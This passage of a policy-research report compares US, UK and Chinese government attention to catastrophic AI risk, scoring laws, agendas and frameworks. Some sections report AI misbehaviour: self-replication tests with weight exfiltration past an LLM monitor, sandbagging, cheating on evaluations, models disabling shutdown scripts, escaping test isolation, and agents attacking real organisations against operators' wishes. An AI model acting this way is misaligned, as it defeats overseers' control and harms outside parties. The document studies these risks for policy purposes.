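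Only the last can apply before anyone gets hurt. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, but a developer may have to report a model that hides its actions during ordinary coding work. A developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into another company's systems without deceiving the developer or injuring anyone, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. Under the EU's code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

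State laws set a shorter reporting deadline than the EU code when lives are at risk. A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the EU code allows ten days for the first report of a death.

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. Until the first totals appear, outsiders cannot tell from official figures how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

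California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a problem have to rely on the state's general whistle-blower law.

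Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all three. The mistake is small, but a coder who relied on the summary would give California too low a score. The summary is right that New York's Act has no whistle-blower provisions.

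*Penalties.* Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in the table. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and trivial for the biggest developers. Several violations could multiply the penalty, but the total would still be unlikely to approach the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

None of the three laws lets the state withdraw a dangerous model from the market. From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model there until they file a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety. California may soon go further, though its latest proposals are not yet law. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency shutdown powers,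 baseline safety standards, compulsory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

A law's dates matter as much as the duties it imposes. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July 2026. A count of enacted laws in December 2026 would include three, but only one binds a developer today.

### The attempt to override the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law on a subject by passing a federal law. Supporters of preemption have tried several times to override state AI laws, and members of both parties have opposed them. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then pressed for similar language in the annual defence bill. Reason (2025) reported that several House Republicans opposed this as federal overreach, and that their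 majority leader, Steve Scalise, thought the defence bill was the wrong place for it.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the order's argument that too much state regulation will hold back innovation and that 50 different sets of rules will make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. The order also promised a proposal for a national standard, which the White House published in March 2026 as a policy framework. According to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), the framework sets out policies that the administration considers "minimally burdensome" and wants Congress to enact in place of state regulation. The administration has singled out New York's RAISE Act as an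 example of the "woke" state laws it considers dangerous.

Neither an executive order nor a White House framework can repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to preempt it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. Federal agencies might therefore be able to exempt a developer from parts of the law through contracts, without a vote in Congress, though the word "strictly" suggests that a court would read the exception narrowly.

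People can support preemption and still take catastrophic risk seriously. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, discusses Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework and argues that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the state rules. On this view, a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws on frontier models are nearly identical. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

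### Whether state law counts as American attention

The best reason to count state law is that the main American developers fall under it. A company cannot easily apply one safety framework to a model in California and another in Texas, so a duty in one large state affects what the company does everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center goes further and says that the states' laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. That comparison is fair for safety frameworks and incident reports, but not for enforcement powers.

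The state laws are worth counting even though Congress may override them, perhaps before the Illinois audits begin. That risk is the main argument against counting them, but legislators can repeal almost any rule, and excluding every law with powerful opponents would leave a researcher little to code. The risk of preemption is a reason to date the result and to expect it to change.

A better objection is that the state laws do not express the national government's position, which would be true even if those laws were perfectly secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling to. Attributing his signature to "the United States" would mean treating a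 complaint about federal inaction as evidence of federal concern.

Whether to count state law depends on the purpose of the comparison. A funder who wants to know what American developers must do about catastrophic risk should include it, because California's duties apply to those companies now. A diplomat preparing for talks between the US and China should leave it out of the main score, because the federal officials in those talks do not represent California and may be trying to overturn its law.

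### Separate scores for the two levels

| Form of attention | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | 1 for CBRN and cyber offence and 0 for loss of control in the AI Action Plan; bills counted separately | 2 for all three pathways |
| Duty | None of general application | Moderate; only California's in force |
| Enforcement | Ad hoc | Early |
| Resources | Moderate, but unmeasured | Low |

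The federal score for mention is based on the Action Plan because it is the broadest current statement of the executive's policy. If the score were based on bills in Congress instead, the FRONTIER Act, which borrows California's definition, would earn a 2 on all three pathways. The Kill Switch bill expressly covers loss of control, where the gap between the two branches is widest.

The duties in state law rate only as moderate because, unlike the EU's Article 55, they mostly require companies to disclose information and keep their own promises. California's coverage of internal use counts in its favour but doesn't make up for the lack of any power to stop a release.

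Enforcement is the hardest row to score. The federal entry depends on Lieu's account of a single directive. In California, officials are still deciding how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that their choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The first anonymised totals in January 2027 will provide some evidence by showing how many incidents the state reviewed, but they won't show how many companies failed to report.

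CAISI gives the federal government some technical capacity to test models for CBRN and cyber risks, but its staff and money also go to work on standards and foreign competition. The states have little comparable capacity, and under these laws their agencies mainly receive and review reports. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new office, so the office's budget may grow without a dispute in the legislature.

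If Congress enacted a preemptive law like the Senate negotiators' draft, the federal government would go from no general duty to a strong one, while the states' score for duty could fall to zero. A combined American score might hardly change, even though the country would have replaced one system of regulation with another.

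## Reading the United Kingdom: an institute's priorities in place of a statute

The UK has no law on frontier models for a coder to read. British attention to catastrophic risk shows mainly in what the AI Security Institute studies, funds and publishes, none of which places obligations on companies. A research programme can show what officials worry about and how much they spend on it, so it counts towards mention and resources but not duty.

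### From Bletchley to a change of name

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. Under the codebook it scores 1 for cyber offence and loss of control, because the word "catastrophic" alone doesn't indicate how many people might die or whether people could regain control. Its mention of biotechnology is a borderline case for CBRN misuse. Because all four jurisdictions signed the declaration, it raises their scores equally and doesn't help distinguish them.

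The government set up the AI Safety Institute the same month. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, the institute was the first state-sponsored organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would continue to study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

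The AI Security Institute also continued to address loss of control after it was renamed. A month later, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* still listed the possibility that developers could lose control of highly intelligent systems. In May, its *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* described research on systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control, and warned that no known technical safeguard is reliable once AI reaches roughly human-level general ability.

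Dropping bias does not reduce the institute's work on catastrophe, because bias scores 0 under the codebook. Its new work on crime also scores 0. A coder who tracked the word "safety" would instead record a fall in British attention in February 2025.

### Coding by headings

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk.

| Risk area | What the institute studies | Score |
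|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that helps with cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | 1 |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks | 1 |
| Autonomous systems | AI that causes catastrophic harm by itself or escapes human control | 2 |
| Criminal misuse | AI that helps with crimes such as embezzlement | 0 |
| Societal resilience | Overreliance on AI, unstable markets, changes in the labour market | 0 |
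| Human influence | Manipulation, deception and emotional dependence | 0 |

Autonomous systems scores 2 because the institute plans to study whether models would try to "permanently circumvent human control". This is a loss of control with no clear way to reverse it, which neither the EU's code nor the American AI Action Plan describes. The agenda also explains how the institute tests for it. Researchers break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and build a test for each. For self-replication, they wrote 50 tasks. In one test, a model has to copy another model's weights out of a system while doing legitimate work, and avoid detection by a language model that monitors it.

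The score for dual-use science is less certain. The institute withholds all details of this work, and the area scores 1 only because the agenda's introduction mentions chemical and biological risks. A fuller text might well score 2.

In its work on human influence, the institute warns that widespread manipulation could create "large-scale social instability". Stock references to social stability in Chinese rules score 0 under the codebook, so for consistency this passage must too. But the institute also regards a model's ability to deceive people as a step towards loss of control, so some of its work on human influence is relevant to catastrophic risk.

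Half of the institute's risk-area headings concern catastrophic risk. Counting headings is quick and easy to repeat, but it gives each area equal weight regardless of how many people work on it.

### Coding by outputs and by money

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 41 posts published from 1 January to 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, 11 are about models that act against instructions, evade oversight or probe the limits of their test environment, or about research to prevent such behaviour. Eight are about cyberattacks or defence against them, and two are about biology. The other 20 cover subjects such as software tools, partnerships, fraud and AI's effect on office work.

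The institute published both biology posts on 26 October, so a coder who stopped a day earlier would have found none that year. Their absence until then is much more likely to reflect secrecy than a loss of British government interest in biological weapons, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one.

The count for loss of control has the opposite problem, because several of the 11 posts describe models that cheat on tests or break out of a test environment, which is only Deviation and so scores 0. The count is therefore a better measure of what the institute's staff work on than of how much they write about catastrophe.

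Money is the hardest of the three to code. The institute's budget can't be divided by risk, so a coder has to rely on grants. The largest identifiable programme is the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for its first 60 projects in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the project two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. An earlier "systemic safety" scheme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so it cost at most £4 million.

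| Method | Loss of control | Cyber offence | CBRN misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda headings (6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Posts in 2026, to 26 October (41) | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Grants | £27 million | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The £27 million includes contributions from outside partners and may cover several years, so dividing it by the annual budget would give a meaningless percentage. On another page, the AI Security Institute puts its grants at more than £15 million. A coder who finds only that figure would underestimate alignment research funding by almost half.

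Loss of control is a priority by all three methods, but CBRN misuse ties for first by headings, ranks last by outputs, and can't be ranked by money. Headings are the best basis for the mention score because secrecy affects them least. The grants belong under resources, and the posts are mainly useful for checking whether the institute still follows its agenda, which is 19 months old.

### What the testing has found

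The AI Security Institute tests models before and after companies release them. It tested two early ones, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, jointly with its American counterpart before release, and reported on them in November and December 2024. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly with government and the companies, so a study of British attention based on public documents would have missed most of this work for two years.

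The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of these results. On loss of control, the institute found that models could sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when testers told them to, but it had no evidence yet that they spontaneously tried to do so or to replicate themselves, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Safeguards against misuse, including help with biological weapons, were improving, but testers could still bypass them in some way on every system they tried, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

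Later evidence has weakened the reassuring half of the first finding. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. That summer, during a routine cyber test, agents under the institute's supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. The model acted against its operators' wishes without being told to, although the attack involved neither sandbagging nor self-replication.

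The institute disclosed the incident itself. No British law would have obliged a private laboratory to do the same.

On 30 November the institute's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The quoted passages score 1 for loss of control because they don't indicate whether people could regain it. They are still striking evidence of attention, since heads of government rarely read out such warnings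 from their own officials.

### The law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", BusinessCloud reported. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government chose to include AI in other reforms, such as a bill that would let businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

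The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal content that AI generates. According to Rough, they had not used it by October. Rules on illegal images would score 0 even if ministers made them.

The incidents of summer 2026 raised the question of a law again in Parliament. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told MPs that people's ability to understand, secure and control AI systems had to advance with the systems' capabilities. But in a letter of 23 September to another committee, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential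 interventions under consideration".

By 12 October he was saying the government would "legislate wherever necessary". That day the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that evades human oversight, and that it would look at how to identify and report near misses. Ministers went further later that month by tabling a clause on inspecting AI companies, but the bill is about cybersecurity and would not by itself deliver what the manifesto promised.

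Parliamentary committees want more than this, though not always because of catastrophic risk. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The main risks in the committee's own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), are discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of an effective remedy. All three score 0, although Woollacott's headline suggests a frontier AI bill.

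The November report from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee deals much more directly with catastrophic risk. Besides the gaps in model access and incident reporting, it found that Britain has no power to stop a dangerous release, no independent check on companies' safety claims and too few controls on models that companies use internally. It also calls for stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Its proposed remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

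Pressure was still growing on 4 December, when the technology committee's chair called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (PoliticsHome, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). Committees can question ministers and publish recommendations, but they don't set government policy, so a comparison should list their warnings separately, as it does with bills in Congress.

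### Expertise that depends on consent

Narayan defended the British approach in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech that opened with the history of the cotton mills. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

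Britain has a strong claim to lead on expertise. Narayan put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred, while the EU's AI safety unit has about 40 people in all. In its 2025 agenda, the institute called itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its staff have found serious problems in models from the leading companies, and those companies still work with it.

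But the law let factory inspectors enter a mill without the owner's agreement, and the institute has no comparable power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. In October, Narayan told companies that they should not release a system whose risks they can't control, but he could not require them to comply.

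Because testing requires a company's consent, the institute's published evaluations show which companies agreed to a test, but they can't show which ones refused or handed over a model too late for the results to matter.

One reply to this objection is that the institute doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. It found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so it can examine fairly recent capabilities without anyone's help. It still needs consent to test the most dangerous models, which are the newest closed ones.

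The other reply is that a British statute might achieve little, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU does for its own market. A company might then release its models later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU. That is a real drawback, but it is a weak argument against compulsory incident reports, which would give a company little reason to delay a release.

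Voluntary access also makes the institute depend on its reputation, and therefore on a few people. The witness list for the committee's October hearing describes the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as the co-founder of another organisation (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026)). A legal right of access would remain when such people leave.

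The claim that Britain leads in state capacity is convincing if capacity means resources. But it doesn't address the committee's complaint about who decides when the institute and a company disagree, and at present the company decides.

### How the UK scores

| Form of attention | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | 2 for loss of control, 1 for CBRN and cyber offence | The agenda describes a permanent loss of control. It names the other two pathways without indicating how many people might die. |
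| Duty | None | No statute requires developers to manage catastrophic risk. |
| Enforcement | None | There is no duty to enforce. |
| Resources | High | The institute has a planned budget of £60 million a year and over a hundred technical experts, though some of them work on crime and other subjects. |

The UK's score of 2 for loss of control depends on which document is scored. Researchers can write freely about the worst that might happen because their agenda binds no one. If the score were based on the Cabinet Office's October announcement instead, it would fall to 1, the same as the EU's.

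The duty score could rise in 2027 if Parliament passes the clause on inspections. Companies would then have to let the government examine their systems, and the institute would no longer have to rely on their goodwill. The rise should be slight, because a duty to admit inspectors is narrower than a duty to reduce the risks they find. Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency. His principles include human control and independent verification, but a compact would raise the duty score only if Parliament turned it into law.

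## Reading China: documents that mention loss of control

China's fullest official account of catastrophic AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which, like Britain's fullest account, binds no company. The standards committee TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. Unlike Britain, China also has binding national rules for AI companies, but these deal mostly with what a model may output. The framework shows officials preparing for AI that escapes human control, a subject the binding rules barely mention, so a coder's findings will depend on which documents they read.

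### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, three of which match the codebook's named pathways. AI could help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses. It could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It might also one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 lists this risk last, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

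The committee paired each risk with countermeasures in a table. To prevent misuse for weapons, companies should remove features that people might abuse and trace how customers use their systems. Developers should also keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training data. For uncontrollable AI, the only technical measure listed is efficient emergency controls for systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. Those controls might help a power company shut down a faulty scheduling system, but it is hard to see how they would stop a system that had already copied itself to someone else's servers.

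Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the new version's main passages on catastrophe. TC260 now explained that models may learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their broad training data, and that extremists or terrorists could draw on this knowledge to make and use such weapons. The committee also described a possible sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, seek power and end up "vying with humanity for control".

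The remedies improved too. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that version 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations and calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer were less impressed by its treatment of models whose weights anyone can download. TC260 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another.

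Version 2.0 also added a third class, "derivative" risks, which covers wider effects on society such as lost jobs, and put loss of control in that class. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as already having three classes, but the official English text has two. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards office that monitors China, reports that the new version grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

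TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the Chinese preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The committee also calls for research on shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI. The first principle in version 1.0 included timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 also lists threats to human survival and development.

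In 2024 TC260 treated disobedience by models as speculation about the future, but in 2026 it lists it among the inherent flaws of today's models, alongside made-up answers and weak safeguards. The committee warns that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer.

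The codebook's scores are a poor measure of this change. The contest with humanity imagined in version 2.0 scores 2 for loss of control because people would struggle to contain it. The incidents in version 3.0 are real, but they count as Deviation and score 0 because people contained them. A coder who added up the scores might conclude that TC260 had become less concerned, when it had started describing real events. The broad count avoids this mistake because it includes every passage with a loss-of-control tag.

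None of the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview that regulators can still use version 3.0 as a yardstick for companies (reproduced in 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that expects an inspection therefore has some reason to follow it. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the first version as "enacted", so anyone who filters that archive for enacted documents will count voluntary guidance together with statutes.

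### Where the framework ranks

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The framework belongs near the voluntary end.

| Text | Kind | What it contains | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the 20th Central Committee | Party decision | Oversight systems to ensure AI safety | Indirect |
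| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Instructions from the top leader | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Indirect |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Statute | AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | Binding law, but general wording |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | AI security incidents on a list of things to monitor | Indirect |
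| Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Regulation | Security assessment before release, mainly for content | Binding |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | "Operational loss of control" | Guidance |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | National standard | 31 kinds of risk, mostly to do with content and rights | Recommended |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Technical document | Loss of control and catastrophic risk | Voluntary |

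The leaders' statements carry the most political weight but give little detail. At the Politburo session, Xi Jinping asked for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". In July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Shanghai remark scores 1 for loss of control. The Politburo remark scores 0 because Xi named neither a pathway nor large-scale harm, although it may have moved more officials to act.

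The emergency plan is the easiest of these documents to over-read. It shows that officials expect AI emergencies but gives little indication of how large they expect them to be. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The paper infers that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risk, which it defines as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Those figures match the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters, but it is the paper that applies that tier to AI. The emergency plan also lists network data security, where an incident can be serious without killing anyone.

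TC260's 2025 companion guide for providers of generative AI gives a better idea of what those emergencies might be. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. According to Zhang and colleagues, it includes AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among many other problems. Most of this is ordinary security work, though a company that practised it would be better prepared for a catastrophe.

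Under the 2023 measures, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. It has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. These requirements depend on a model's influence on the public, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen faces no extra test for that reason, however capable it is. The EU and the American states instead choose which models to regulate by computing power, which is a crude measure but is at least related to what a model can do.

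The national standard of April 2025 turns these measures into detailed tests. Its 31 kinds of risk cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260 removed a mention of chemical and biological weapons while redrafting a safety standard. The committee may have had good reasons, such as doubt that companies could run the tests. But the removed words might have led to a routine test, and the framework that still contains CBRN warnings is voluntary.

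The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is a diplomatic document that proposes international cooperation on AI, including on safety. It imposes no duties on Chinese companies.

### The Qiushi essay and the promise of a law

Official language became much stronger in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the essay also warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The passage scores 2 for loss of control. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of version 2.0, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

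The essay in the Party journal is, like a speech, evidence of what the Party allows its most authoritative writers to say, rather than a statement of policy. This matters because officials elsewhere in the system can now raise the subject with less risk to themselves. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

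A law would be stronger evidence. In August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the state economic planning agency went a little further, saying China would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Neither statement commits the government to rules on catastrophic risk. The standards could mean either tests for dangerous capabilities or more of the content checks that companies already perform.

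### What has followed from a mention

One reason to take the framework seriously is that Chinese officials often turn guidance into rules quickly. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 drafted a plan for standards to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary guidance on AI risk from America's standards agency, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

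By October 2025, the standards furthest along were for labelling AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fake videos but does nothing about a model that has escaped. The speed of the process is therefore a reason to expect rules of some kind, but not necessarily rules on catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and argues that it keeps its influence by updating the framework annually.

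The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 are the best example of a catastrophic concern moving towards practice. According to The Straits Times, they call for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The phrase probably means an agent that misbehaves in use, such as one that deletes files, so the codebook classes it as Deviation. But a company that can reliably stop such an agent already has part of what it would need in a more serious loss of control.

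Officials acknowledge that China's system for checking AI companies is still incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on the website of China's national radio (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says that China urgently needs regular expert testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safety guardrails. Another official describes a system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. If it works, China will have something close to the independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028. However, of the tests Wang lists, only the guardrail test bears directly on whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

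### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have made promises that sound much like those of American companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. A revised text of July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues read the new wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but a company could keep that promise without testing for biological weapons.

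The most detailed Chinese text on catastrophic risk comes from outside government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework that sets two kinds of threshold for developers. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or public release. A model crosses one red line for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names published tests of biological knowledge that developers can use to measure how close a model is to that line. It also sets thresholds for cyber offence and loss of control. These thresholds resemble the risk tiers in the EU's code, except that no regulator receives the results. Under the rules for selecting documents, the framework belongs in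 the table of company papers and does not count towards the government's score.

Although these documents mention loss of control, only three of the 13 Chinese developers in one survey had published results of risk evaluations. The survey measures disclosure, so it is weaker evidence of how many developers test their models. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. A company may fear that publishing such results would attract criticism at home or American sanctions. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has tested its models.

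State bodies have filled a small part of this gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute close to the government, examined 15 code-writing models and rated two of them high-risk, partly because of how often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code. CAICT's general safety benchmark also covers "appeal for power", which is close to loss of control. But *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, found that the benchmark's update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

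Chinese models are now capable enough for loss of control to matter. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The same month Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that its risk indices for leading models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In September it reported that the developer of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages. A staged release is consistent with caution, but companies also stage releases because they are short of computing power.

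Some Chinese developers are pursuing the self-improving AI that TC260's preface warns about. Zhipu, which makes GLM, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American companies have similar aims, and official concern has not yet stopped developers in either country from pursuing them.

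### Three readings of the same documents

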